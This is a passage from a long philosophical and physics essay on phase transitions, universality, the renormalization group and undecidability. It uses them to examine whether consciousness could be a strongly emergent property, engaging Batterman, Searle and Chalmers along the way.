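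Menon and Callender also question whether the infinite limit picks out the right cases. Matter held together by gravity has no well-defined thermodynamic limit, and neither do small clusters of sodium atoms, though both can change abruptly. For such systems, some physicists use a definition that works for a finite number of particles. They plot an isolated system's temperature against its energy and look for a stretch where temperature falls as energy rises. Menon and Callender don't claim that this or any other definition matches every use of the term "phase transition" in thermodynamics. They compare phase transitions with can openers, which are real although molecular theory has no category for them.

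*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) takes a similar view, treating the transitions of large finite systems as incipient singularities. According to Fraser, Butterfield, Norton, and Menon and Callender all reply that the limit succeeds because of features that infinite systems share with large finite ones.

### Two limits at the critical point

Batterman's argument about explanation is harder to answer. To explain why different materials behave alike at a critical point, physicists use the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail. They look for a fixed point, a description that further averaging leaves unchanged. A finite magnet runs out of detail to average. If each round merges blocks three spins wide, a magnet 1,000 spins wide is barely more than one block wide after six rounds.

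Palacios points out that the standard calculation takes both the number of particles N and the number of rounds of averaging n to infinity, and that the order of these limits matters. If N goes to infinity first, repeated averaging leads to the fixed point that gives the right critical exponents, the powers with which quantities vanish or diverge near the critical point. If n goes to infinity while N is finite, the calculation ends at a trivial fixed point, which describes either complete order or complete disorder and gives no exponents.

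Batterman wrote in 2017 that anyone who calls the infinite limits a mere convenience should be able to explain how to find a fixed point without infinitely many rounds. He said he had not seen even a sketch of how to do it.

Palacios replies that for a finite system one should stop averaging before the system's size affects the result. Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut showed, in an idealized case, that a system that starts close enough to the critical point approaches the fixed point and stays near it for many rounds before drifting away. During those rounds, one can calculate the exponents to a good approximation. Simulations support this. In one that Palacios describes, a finite Ising lattice behaved like an infinite one after two rounds of averaging but diverged from it after more. One therefore needs enough rounds to remove the peculiarities of the material, but not so many that the edges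 of the sample matter.

This gives Batterman a way to calculate the exponents of a finite magnet, but not quite the explanation he asked for. The calculation works because it passes near a fixed point, and that fixed point belongs to infinite systems. Menon and Callender accept that a list of finite systems that happen to behave alike would not explain why they do. They treat 1/N as one more quantity that changes with each round of averaging. Infinite systems are then the special case where 1/N is zero, and the fixed points are found there. A physicist can use facts about that special case to understand finite systems close to it without assuming that any real magnet is infinite.

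The philosopher Margaret Morrison, like Batterman, stresses that behavior near a critical point hardly depends on microscopic details. A complete causal account of the atoms in one magnet would therefore be the wrong kind of explanation for the behavior it shares with a fluid. Palacios agrees that this conflicts with requiring every reductive explanation to trace the microscopic mechanism, but denies that it threatens the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics.

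Batterman and Morrison are persuasive about what it takes to understand critical behavior. But this doesn't establish strong emergence, because the magnetization of a finite magnet still follows from its spins and their interactions.

For minds, an appeal to the singularity would also prove too much. A brain has finitely many neurons, so no brain could have a property that existed only at infinite N. A brain could have a steep change in some measurable quantity, but if experience is strictly all or nothing, the physics of a finite brain would supply no matching step. Either experience would have to fade in over a narrow range, or some further law would have to fix the exact point on the slope where it begins.

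### What sharpens a transition and what drives it

The equation for the mean-field magnet doesn't include the number of spins, N. Temperature and coupling determine whether the magnet orders, and N determines only how sharply it does so.

Adding spins to a magnet that is too hot therefore doesn't order it, but makes its disorder clearer. At 10 percent above Tc, a hundred spins have a typical magnetization of 0.26, because small groups often have more spins pointing one way than the other. For ten thousand spins the figure is 0.03, and for 8.6 × 10^10 it is about 0.00001.

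Adding parts can even destroy order. Suppose each spin in a single row is coupled only to its two neighbors, and a break between an up stretch and a down stretch requires an energy of ten times kT. About one link in 22,000 will then be a break. A row of a thousand spins will usually point all one way, but a row of a million will have about 45 breaks. Such a row has no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero, however long it is.

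Size can drive a transition when it also changes another quantity. In the mean-field magnet, the pull between any two spins weakens as spins are added, so the total pull on each spin stays the same. If each pair kept its full strength, the total pull on a spin would grow with N, and so would Tc. A hot, disordered magnet would then become ordered once it had enough spins.

The same is true of a random network. If the link probability stays at 0.001, the network reaches its threshold, an average of one link per point, at about 1,000 points. If the average instead stays at half a link per point as the network grows, a giant cluster never forms. The atomic pile is a third case, because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through leakage.

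The claim that a brain or an artificial network became conscious by growing is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how the network grew. A network can grow while each unit keeps the same number of connections at the same strength, or each unit can gain connections as the network grows. In models like these, only the second kind of growth pushes the system toward the threshold. If an experiment changes both the number of units and the connections per unit, we can't tell which change mattered.

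Finite-size scaling can test whether a steep change is a rounded phase transition. In the mean-field magnet, plotting the typical size of m·N^(1/4) against t·N^(1/2) puts data from large magnets of different sizes on a single curve near Tc. A change that is equally steep at every size fails this test, however steep it is.

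## Universality: why a fluid and a magnet behave alike at the critical point

Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31°C and water at 374°C. Manganese fluoride, a crystal whose spins all lie along one axis, loses its magnetic order at about −206°C. These materials have almost nothing in common chemically, but order disappears from all of them in the same way. Just below the critical temperature, the order parameter (a density difference in the fluids, a magnetization in the crystal) is proportional to |t|^β, where t is again the relative distance from the critical temperature and β is about 0.33 in each case. The power β is one of the critical exponents, and universality means that different materials share them.

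### One exponent, many materials

An exponent of 0.33 means that you have to get about eight times closer to the critical temperature to halve the difference in density between water and steam. Mean-field theory predicts four times, because its equation m = tanh(m·Tc/T) reduces to m ≈ √(3|t|) when m is small, which gives an exponent of 0.5. The difference between 0.33 and 0.5 is large enough to measure in experiments.

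The evidence from fluids came before any theory that could explain it. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) recounts how E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids in 1945, scaling density and temperature by each fluid's critical values. The points fell on a single curve, which a cube root fits well. In 1962, Peter Heller and George Benedek found that a cube root also describes the magnetization in manganese fluoride. Neighboring spins in that crystal point in opposite directions, so Heller and Benedek tracked the magnetization of one of the two sets of spins.

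Early values of the exponent β were rough, and figures from 1971 that Batterman reprints give 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon. By 1977 experimenters had a seven-layered thermostat to hold a fluid's temperature steady, and Physics Today (1977) reported exponents near those of the Ising model. The same article shows that measurements on five fluids, including water and helium, fall on one curve after rescaling, so the fluids share a whole function as well as a few exponents. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* collects dozens of calculations for the three-dimensional Ising model, the most precise of which gives β = 0.3265. A simulated fluid gives 0.322 ± 0.018, a less precise value because fluids are much harder to compute accurately.

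Materials with the same exponents form a universality class. In 1971 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that a material's class depends on the number of dimensions it extends in and the symmetry of its ordered state. The range of the forces matters too, as the last row shows.

| Arrangement of spins | β |
|---|---|
| Flat sheet, each spin up or down, short-range forces | 1/8 |
| Three dimensions, each spin up or down, short-range forces | 0.326 |
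| Three dimensions, spins free to point in any direction, short-range forces | about 0.37 |
| Every spin coupled equally to all the others | 1/2 |

Fluids belong in the second row along with magnets with a single axis. So do pairs of liquids that mix above a certain temperature and separate below it, and some protein solutions.

Ionic fluids tested the role of the force's range. The electric force between ions is long-range, so physicists expected some of these fluids to follow mean-field theory, and early experiments seemed to agree. According to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, the consensus now is that they all have the Ising exponents, though sometimes only extremely close to the critical point. Opposite charges gather around each ion and cancel its force at a distance, so the effective force is short-range.

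### Renormalizing a random lattice

Near its critical point a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapor inside larger droplets. The size of the largest ones is the correlation length, ξ, and it grows without limit as the fluid approaches the critical point. When the droplets are about as big as a wavelength of light, a clear fluid turns milky. A droplet that size contains a huge number of molecules, so it is plausible that the shape of one molecule has little effect on how it behaves. Physicists use the renormalization group to work this idea out mathematically.

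The calculation is easiest to follow for percolation, a model with no forces and no temperature. Each site on a triangular lattice is filled at random with probability p. At low p the filled sites form small clusters, and at high enough p a connected path of filled sites runs from one side of the lattice to the other.

Now divide the lattice into triangles of three neighboring sites and replace each triangle with one larger site. Count the new site as full if at least two of the three old ones were, since two full sites can carry a path across the triangle. All three are full with probability p³, and exactly two are full with probability 3p²(1 − p). The new sites are therefore full with probability

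p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

They form another triangular lattice, with a spacing √3 times as large, so you can repeat the step. If p starts at 0.45, it falls to 0.425, 0.389, 0.336 and then 0.263, and after a few more rounds the lattice is practically empty. If p starts at 0.55, it rises to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664 and then 0.737, and continues toward 1.

Setting p' equal to p gives three fixed points: 0, 1/2 and 1. At 0 the lattice is empty, and at 1 it is full. At 1/2 the lattice has clusters of every size and looks the same after each round of averaging, so 1/2 is the threshold, which is the exact value for this lattice.

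The exponent comes from how fast p moves away from 1/2. The slope of p' there is 6p(1 − p) = 3/2, so each round multiplies a small distance from the threshold by 3/2. Each round also divides the correlation length by √3, because the clusters are the same but the ruler is longer. If ξ is proportional to |p − 1/2|^(−ν), both can be true only if (3/2)^ν = √3, and so

ν = ln(√3)/ln(3/2) ≈ 1.35.

The exact value is 4/3, which Stanislav Smirnov and Wendelin Werner proved in 2001. The calculation is slightly off because the majority rule doesn't always preserve connections between sites. Two neighboring triangles can both count as full even though their full sites don't touch, and a lone full site can carry a path through a triangle that counts as empty. Still, an error of under 2 percent is remarkably small for a formula that considers only three sites at a time.

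On a square lattice, the threshold is about 0.593 instead of 0.5, but physicists expect the same exponent of 4/3, and simulations support this. The threshold depends on the lattice, much as the critical temperature depends on the fluid.

### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Percolation needs only one number, p, but a real magnet has a coupling between nearest neighbors, weaker ones between more distant spins, and others that the averaging creates. Each round of averaging changes all of them. Near a fixed point, each round simply multiplies certain combinations of the couplings by fixed factors. A combination is relevant if it grows from round to round and irrelevant if it shrinks toward zero (Franklin 2018, *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*).

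*Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives estimates from which the factors for the three-dimensional Ising model can be calculated. With blocks three spins wide, each round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 5.72 and the strength of any outside field by about 15. These are the relevant quantities. The differences between materials lie in the irrelevant quantities, which shrink. The one that shrinks most slowly is multiplied by about 0.4 each round, so less than half a percent of it is left after six rounds.

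The exponent β can be calculated in the same way as ν was for percolation. Each round multiplies |t| by 5.72, taking the magnet further below its critical temperature, and so multiplies its magnetization by about 1.767. Since the magnetization is proportional to |t|^β, 5.72^β must equal 1.767, which makes β about 0.326. The calculation uses no property of any particular material.

Having two relevant quantities also explains why an experimenter must adjust two things to find a critical point, temperature and field for a magnet or temperature and pressure for a fluid. It also explains why a fluid can behave like a magnet there, even though liquid and vapor are not mirror images of each other as a magnet's up and down states are. Near the critical point, this asymmetry fades along with the other details.

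The influence of microscopic detail fades gradually as a system approaches its critical point, which makes the exponent β hard to measure. Too far from the critical point, the remaining influence shifts the apparent exponent. Very close to it, a tiny drift in temperature spoils the reading. Earlier experiments on a mixture of n-heptane and nitrobenzene had given values of β above the theoretical one, a result Fameli and Balzarini (2006) call unusual in *The coexistence curve of the n-heptane+nitrobenzene mixture near its consolute point*.

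A recent theorem constrains the exponents without any averaging. Reehorst (2026), in *Region bounds, error margins and certified positivity in the numerical conformal bootstrap*, considered three-dimensional critical states with an up–down symmetry, one relevant quantity that changes sign when up and down are swapped, and at most one that doesn't. Given some technical conditions and a starting range for one of the two numbers that determine β, a computer-checked proof puts β between 0.28 and 0.38, well below mean-field theory's 0.5. Numerical estimates are far more precise. For example, the values in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) give 0.3264.

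The theorem's assumptions don't include atoms, spins or forces, which strongly supports Kadanoff's idea that dimension and symmetry largely determine how a system behaves at its critical point. But the theorem doesn't establish that water satisfies those assumptions. Reehorst also points out that nobody has proved that a single fixed point describes both fluids and magnets, although physicists generally believe it.

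### Batterman on multiple realizability

In philosophy of mind, multiple realizability is the idea that one kind of state can occur in different materials. Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s to argue against the theory that mental states are brain states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, his premises are that some mental kinds can occur in distinct physical kinds, and that a mental kind that can do so isn't identical to any one of them. For example, if an octopus can feel pain, then pain isn't identical to a particular state of human neurons. Polger and Shapiro (2023) note in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that the argument also serves as a general model for the autonomy of sciences such as psychology.

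Putnam assumes in his argument that different materials can be in the same kind of state. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, asks how that is possible. In his view, universality is multiple realizability in physics, and the renormalization group explains it by showing that the differences between materials are irrelevant. He thinks the same strategy could work elsewhere. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) observes that Batterman treats critical points as the model for a much wider kind of explanation that also covers buckling struts and sex ratios in animal populations.

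This has some appeal. The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, thought that even if a huge computer solved the quantum equations for a material and produced the right exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent has that value.

Alexander Reutlinger and Marc Lange think the explanation is more ordinary than Batterman suggests. In their view, fluids and magnets behave alike because they share certain features, namely their dimension and symmetry. Batterman replies that one has to show why those features are the ones that matter. He seems right, since fluids and magnets are also both made of atoms, and that doesn't explain why they share the critical exponent 0.326.

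But showing that a detail makes no difference is still a way of reasoning from the parts. Batterman denies this, and says of the renormalization group and a related method, "They are not bottom-up derivational explanations." Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, quotes the remark and argues against it. The renormalization group method assumes that a critical system looks the same at every scale, and Franklin explains why a fluid does so in terms of its molecules. Below the critical point, it takes energy to turn liquid into vapor. At the critical point, that energy falls to zero and the fluid becomes extremely compressible, so bubbles can grow to all sizes, at least between the size of a molecule and the size of the container.

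Franklin concedes that this argument is heuristic, and a magnet would need a different one. That seems acceptable, since the differences between materials can become irrelevant for a different reason in each. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) sees no conflict between universality and reduction. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) leans toward Batterman, because no finite description of the parts makes the shared structure "tractably available." But tractability depends on what physicists can calculate in practice.

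The standard explanation has a gap, and the two sides disagree about where it is. Franklin, building on Mainwood, points out that physicists do the block averaging on one representative model for each class, such as the Ising model, and not on a realistic model of water, so they are assuming that water ends up at the same fixed point. Franklin prefers a version that starts from an equation for the order parameter and shows that, in three dimensions, terms above the sixth power are irrelevant. Batterman objects that this equation already leaves out the molecules and has the symmetry built in, so starting from it assumes what needs to be explained.

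Both criticisms have some force. Franklin admits that nobody can in practice write down the irrelevant terms for a particular fluid. Physicists have excellent reasons to put water in the Ising class, but they have not derived its exponents starting from its molecules. The difficulty of that calculation is no evidence for strong emergence, just as the long wait for a theory of superconductivity was not.

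It is also doubtful that most multiple realizability works like a critical point. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) objects that Batterman's definition of universality would cover the period of a pendulum, which doesn't depend on what the bob is made of. Physicists don't normally call that universality, and it has a simple explanation. A heavier bob is harder to move, but gravity pulls on it harder by the same factor. *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?* (Franklin 2020) makes a similar case with electrical conductivity, which many materials have and which Franklin argues can be explained reductively. If octopuses and people share a kind of pain, the reason might have nothing to do with renormalization.

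### From shared exponents to minds

Rizi's suggestion that consciousness could arise in silicon as well as in neurons depends on consciousness being a well-defined critical phenomenon. If it is, and someone finds an order parameter for consciousness in brains that grows from zero with an exponent of 0.326, and then finds a quantity in a computer chip that grows with the same exponent, would the chip be conscious?

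Water at its critical point has the same exponents as a magnet, but it isn't magnetic. A quantity vanishes in the same way in both, but in water it is a difference in density and in the magnet it is magnetization. The renormalization group doesn't make these the same quantity. Similarly, the matching exponent would show that something in the chip vanishes as consciousness does in the brain. We would need separate evidence that this something was consciousness, and that evidence would make the exponent largely unnecessary.

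Rizi also notes that this kind of universality holds only close to a continuous transition. Further away, the differences between materials matter again, and we couldn't work out the viscosity of water at room temperature by studying a magnet. If people lose consciousness in a discontinuous jump, or if the waking brain is far from any critical point, we would learn little about waking life from shared exponents.

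Universality also doesn't extend to every substrate. The exponent for up-or-down spins depends on dimension and is 1/8 on a flat sheet, so rebuilding a three-dimensional network as a flat one, with links only between neighbors, could change its class even if every unit were a perfect copy. Brains also violate the usual assumptions of renormalization, which *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) lists as homogeneity, symmetry and locality. Neurons come in many types, and long fibers connect distant regions. Some physicists still apply renormalization to recordings of neurons because, as *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) explains, finding that the brain belongs to a known class would justify simple models of it.

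These objections apply to one argument for minds in silicon, and Putnam's argument doesn't rely on critical points. People who expect minds in computers are usually thinking of a different kind of universality. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* reports Turing's view that a machine's physical make-up doesn't matter for a theory of computation.

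A universal computer can reproduce another machine's computation in full detail, but only if someone supplies the program. Water and a magnet need no program to behave alike at their critical points, but they match only after averaging has removed almost everything that distinguishes them. A laptop can simulate a magnet at any temperature without its own chips being anywhere near a critical point. Critical exponents don't help to answer whether running the right program could ever be enough for a mind, which is a question about functionalism.

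## Is consciousness to neurons as liquidity is to molecules?

The best-known comparison between minds and states of matter comes from the philosopher John Searle and involves neither critical points nor computation. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he argues that you can't pull a molecule out of a glass of water and say that it is wet, just as you can't point to a single neuron and say that it is thinking about your grandmother.

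### Searle's glass of water

Searle claims that processes in neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are features of the brain itself, not some further substance. Critics find this suspicious because causes and effects are usually separate things. Searle replies that liquidity is related to water molecules in the same way, and there is nothing mysterious about it. The behavior of the molecules makes the water liquid, and liquidity is a feature of the water they make up. In a talk, *Our shared condition*, he says that liquidity is not "an extra juice" that the molecules squirt out. He adds that a jar of water can go from liquid to solid, and a brain from conscious to unconscious, depending on what their molecules are doing.

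The comparison is stronger than it may look. Liquidity is real, since it lets water pour and fill a cup, yet no single molecule is liquid. People could also know that water's small parts made it liquid long before they knew how. Searle thinks we are in the same position with consciousness, knowing that neurons cause it but not how. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect and that understanding how neurons produce experience may take a revolution in neurobiology. But he notes that life and electromagnetism once seemed just as hard to fit into the physical world.

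Searle's word "cause" creates a difficulty. The philosopher David Papineau remarks that fire gives rise to smoke, but H2O does not give rise to water, because it is water. He was criticizing how other philosophers describe the problem of consciousness, but the remark also applies to Searle. If liquidity just is the molecules' ability to slide past one another, the molecules don't cause it the way fire causes smoke. Searle could drop the word and still say that consciousness is a feature of the whole brain.

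Colin McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, thinks the comparison fails completely. He says that when neurons come together, we get larger pieces of brain tissue, not thoughts. This is a little unfair, because Searle means particular kinds of neural activity, not just a collection of cells. But McGinn is right that we know which relation between molecules makes water liquid but know of no relation between neurons that plainly constitutes a mind.

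### From molecular forces to a flowing liquid

A solid can hold its shape against a steady sideways push, but a liquid flows, and its viscosity measures how strongly it resists flowing. If water fills the gap between two flat plates a distance d apart and the top plate slides at speed v, the force needed per unit area is ηv/d, where η is the viscosity. For water at room temperature, η is about 0.0009 pascal-seconds.

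To derive that number, physicists start with the forces between molecules, which attract at moderate distances and repel when squeezed together. A computer then applies Newton's laws to a few thousand molecules, moving them forward by about a quadrillionth of a second at a time. At each step it adds up the sideways stress σ in the sample, which fluctuates around zero even when nothing is pushing on the water. The viscosity follows from these fluctuations:

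η = (V/kT) ∫ ⟨σ(0)σ(t)⟩ dt,

where V is the volume, the integral runs over all later times t, and the brackets mean an average over many starting moments. The formula combines the size of the chance stresses with how long they last.

A rough estimate shows how water's viscosity arises from its molecules. Each molecule's neighbors hold it in place, so for an instant water resists a sideways push much as a solid would, with a stiffness of around a billion pascals. Within about a trillionth of a second, the neighbors rearrange and the resistance disappears. Multiplying the stiffness by this time gives 0.001 pascal-seconds, close to the measured viscosity.

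In full simulations, one widely used model of water comes within about 5 percent of the measured viscosity, while an older one makes water almost three times too runny. Physicists tuned the forces in both models to fit other properties of water, so neither is derived from the most basic laws, but they did not program the molecules to flow.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids to illustrate effective theories, which predict a system's behavior from a few bulk quantities without tracking each part. Engineers can use a fluid's viscosity, for example, without modeling its individual molecules.

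After this derivation, nothing about liquidity remains to be explained. If the molecules move past one another in this way, the water flows. Describing all their movements correctly and then denying that the water flows would be a contradiction.

### What the derivation leaves out

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, argues that no derivation of this kind could reach experience. Physics describes the world's structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. From such facts, one can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics. Facts about what an experience is like are of a different kind, so they can't be deduced from physics.

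Liquidity causes no trouble for this argument, because viscosity is a relation between force and flow. Chalmers thinks the same is true of much that we call mental, including the ability to tell stimuli apart, report on them and control behavior. Explaining these abilities means finding a mechanism that performs them. He calls explaining them the easy problems, though many remain unsolved, and contrasts these with the hard problem of why any experience accompanies the mechanism.

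In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad made an older version of the argument using ammonia, Anderson's first molecule. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew everything about ammonia's structure. The archangel could presumably calculate the molecule's pyramid shape and how often it turns inside out. It could also predict how ammonia would affect a person's nose and what the person would say. Broad thought it still could not deduce what ammonia smells like.

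If Chalmers is right, a phase transition in the brain wouldn't explain consciousness by itself. He accepts that simple parts can produce very surprising wholes, but the surprises in physics, chemistry and biology are all new structures or new patterns of behavior. A sudden change in how billions of neurons fire together would be another new pattern of behavior.

In a review, *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), Searle attacked Chalmers's argument that consciousness is nonphysical because we can imagine a physically identical world without it. Searle said he could also imagine a world with different laws in which pigs fly, and that this doesn't make flying nonphysical. In an online reply, Chalmers pointed out that the imagined world has to match ours particle for particle. The positions of a pig's particles determine where the pig is, so pigs in that world stay on the ground. He said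 the facts about consciousness, however, also depend on extra laws that connect physical processes with experience. Searle wanted to count such laws among the facts of nature from the start. Chalmers replied that this was his own view, and his argument is the stronger one on this point.

Searle's position is also less simple than the comparison with a glass of water suggests. Willard, in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, quotes him as saying that consciousness is emergent only in the "utterly harmless" sense in which the solidity of ice is. Yet according to *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997), he also holds that consciousness is "ontologically irreducible" to the physical, which nobody would say of solidity. The most charitable reading is that he meant the comparison to show that a feature of a whole can depend entirely on parts that lack it. It does show that, but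 not that we could derive consciousness from neurons as we derive liquidity from molecules.

### A gap in nature or in our thinking

Many philosophers accept that there seems to be a gap between brain and experience but deny that it shows anything nonphysical.

Daniel Dennett thinks that once we explain everything a conscious brain does, including why its owner insists on being conscious, we will have explained consciousness. He compares people who disagree to vitalists, who believed that living things needed some special ingredient. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether physics could explain things organisms do, such as growing and reproducing, and that they stopped doubting when biologists found the mechanisms. With consciousness, he says, the experience itself also needs explaining. He admits that the dispute usually comes down to intuition at this point.

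Other materialists think the gap lies in our concepts. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, and nobody could have found it out by thinking about the word "water." Perhaps experience is likewise a process in the brain, and we can't see this because we think about it in two very different ways, one from having the experience and one from studying the neurons. The color-blind scientist who finally sees red would then gain only a new way of thinking about a fact already known.

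Chalmers objects that the two cases differ. Someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that H2O fills the lakes and flows from taps, and therefore that it is water. On his view, no one could deduce in this way that an experience is identical to a brain process, so we would have to accept the identity as we accept a basic law of physics. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that even facts about water are deducible in this strict way. If they are right, water contrasts less sharply with consciousness than Chalmers needs. But their objection is weaker for liquidity, because we can define liquidity by how a substance responds to a push.

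A third group blames ignorance. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like ancient Greek philosophers told that matter is energy, who would have lacked the concepts to understand how that could be true. McGinn thinks a solution exists but may be beyond human minds. Chalmers expects any future physics to describe only structure and dynamics, with one possible exception. Physics describes what mass and charge do, not what they are in themselves, and if we knew their inner nature, experience might follow from it. That theory would be very different from Searle's, because it would place the missing ingredient in the parts themselves and not in how they combine.

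None of these replies is decisive. We can't currently derive experience from neurons, and everyone except the first group agrees that this is a real gap in our understanding. Calling experience strongly emergent requires the further premise that no improvement in our concepts or knowledge would ever close the gap.

### Magnets that run programs

Consciousness would look less exceptional if physics already contained properties that nobody could derive from the parts. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) set out to prove that such properties exist by designing a magnet that works as a computer. They wanted to strengthen Anderson's argument that we can't reconstruct the world from simple laws.

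Gu and colleagues consider a flat Ising lattice in its lowest-energy state, the one it would settle into at absolute zero. The couplings differ from link to link, in a pattern that repeats across the lattice. They choose the couplings so that each small block has its lowest energy only when the spins on one edge are the correct output for the spins on the opposite edge. For instance, if a block's energy is lowest only when its output spin is 1 for two input spins of 1, and 0 for any other inputs, the block acts as an AND gate.

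A row of such blocks joined together carries out one time step of a cellular automaton, the same kind of system as the Game of Life. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting pattern. When the rest of the lattice is at its lowest possible energy, it records every later step of the automaton. Some automata can run any computer program, so some of these magnets can too.

Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always could. You could then write a program that applies H to its own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops," and stops if the answer is "runs forever." H would be wrong about that program, so no such H exists.

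To make the magnetization depend on this result, Gu and colleagues add large patches of spins that are all 1 when a particular cell is on and all 0 when it is off. The patches are big enough to outweigh the other spins, so the magnetization depends almost entirely on the fraction of cells that are on, averaged over all time. In some automata, that fraction depends on the result of the program. A general method for calculating magnetization from the couplings could therefore be used to solve undecidable problems, so no such method can exist. The same is true for several other quantities, including the correlation length.

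Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum systems. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and it closes at a quantum phase transition. They constructed interactions between quantum particles on a grid so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a program running. If the program stops, it incurs an energy penalty, which determines whether the whole system has a gap. Anyone with a general method for detecting gaps could therefore use it to solve Turing's problem. The paper also shows that for some systems, the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the result from a grid to a line of particles.

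Both constructions need infinitely many particles. With N spins, you can find the lowest energy by calculating the energy of each of the 2^N arrangements. A hundred spins have about 10^30 arrangements, which is far too many to check in practice but still finite. A computer could in principle calculate the energy levels of a finite quantum grid to any accuracy, because they come from a finite table of numbers. A grid with room for a million steps of a program shows only whether the program stops within a million steps. A bigger grid may not settle whether it ever stops, because the program could always stop one step later than the grid has room for.

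The behavior of a finite magnet can still be hard to work out. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete problems in finite ones. Every known general method for solving NP-complete problems takes time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. Physicists might therefore never work out how a particular magnet behaves, but its behavior would still be weakly emergent.

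Gu and colleagues suggest that nobody has found an exact solution to the three-dimensional Ising model because there may be none. That could be true, but the lack of an exact formula is a much smaller obstacle than undecidability. Physicists have no exact formula for the exponent β either, but they know its value to four digits.

### No method is not the same as no fact

Even in an infinite magnet, the parts determine the whole. If the lowest-energy state is unique, two lattices with the same couplings and the same field along the first row have exactly the same magnetization. Every such lattice has a definite magnetization, even though no single method can find it for all of them. Chalmers thinks that the physical facts alone do not determine experience.

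Whether we can deduce a property also depends on what we start from. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers distinguishes between deducing something from the low-level laws and deducing it from all the low-level facts. Gu and colleagues start from the couplings, which are the laws of their model. Someone who knew the direction of every spin would only have to take the average. But Chalmers thinks that even if we knew what every neuron was doing, we still could not deduce the experience.

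Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, try to derive strong emergence from Turing's result anyway. They call a state strongly emergent if no finite amount of computing power available inside the universe could predict it, and grant that such a state might still follow logically from earlier ones. In one example, a robot moves differently depending on the answer to a halting problem too hard to solve with the computing power available in the universe. But if the answer reaches the robot, some physical process carries it there, and the robot's movement follows from that process and its own hardware. They have described a limit on prediction, which is interesting but much weaker than the claim about consciousness.

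### Strong emergence in ordinary solids

The physicists George Ellis and Barbara Drossel argue that ordinary solids and liquids already show strong emergence, and their argument doesn't rely on infinite lattices.

Ellis's main example is the semiconductor. An electron in a silicon crystal moves differently from one in empty space, and it interacts with phonons, packets of vibration that exist only because of the crystal's lattice. The lattice breaks the symmetry of the underlying laws, so you can't deduce its structure from those laws alone. Ellis concludes that the crystal as a whole helps determine what its electrons do.

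The obvious reply is that the lattice consists of silicon nuclei and electrons, and their positions are a fact about the parts, like the handedness of a sugar molecule.

Drossel's argument is harder to dismiss. Nobody derives the properties of a solid by solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for 10^23 particles. Theorists assume that the nuclei have fairly definite positions, and they add probabilities and irreversible heat flow, although the equation is reversible in time. Most physicists regard these additions as approximations. Drossel thinks they show that the equation doesn't fully govern a large, warm object, in which case the microscopic laws would be incomplete.

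The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, makes a general argument against new laws of this sort, though he wasn't answering Ellis or Drossel. In known physics, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location. Carroll agrees that it would be strong emergence if this held for ten electrons but failed for 10^23, where some feature of the whole arrangement started to matter. He says the idea makes sense but is "completely incompatible with everything we know about physics."

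That is somewhat too confident, since nobody has checked the Schrödinger equation particle by particle in a warm solid. Physicists also disagree about how quantum mechanics produces definite outcomes, and Chalmers identifies this as the most likely place for large-scale arrangements to affect small-scale behavior. But the lack of a test is not evidence that the equation fails. Drossel's argument rests mainly on how physicists do their calculations. It would be far more persuasive if a measured property of some solid disagreed with a correct calculation from its atoms.

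Discovering a new law for electrons in crystals would transform physics, but it would not strengthen the analogy between consciousness and liquidity. Chalmers distinguishes emergent behavior from emergent qualities, and such a law would describe more emergent behavior. We would still have to ask why any behavior comes with experience.

Searle's comparison is most useful as a guide to what to look for in the brain. Just as liquidity consists of molecules sliding past one another, consciousness might consist of some collective activity of neurons that is present in people who are awake and absent in people under anesthesia. A good theory of that activity might explain why consciousness disappears at one dose of a drug and not at another, as the theory of water explains why it freezes at 0°C. But you could know how every neuron in a brain is firing and, at least for now, still wonder whether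 it feels like anything to have that brain, whereas you can't sensibly wonder whether the water in a glass is liquid once you know how its molecules are moving.

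## The Hopfield network: a phase transition in memory

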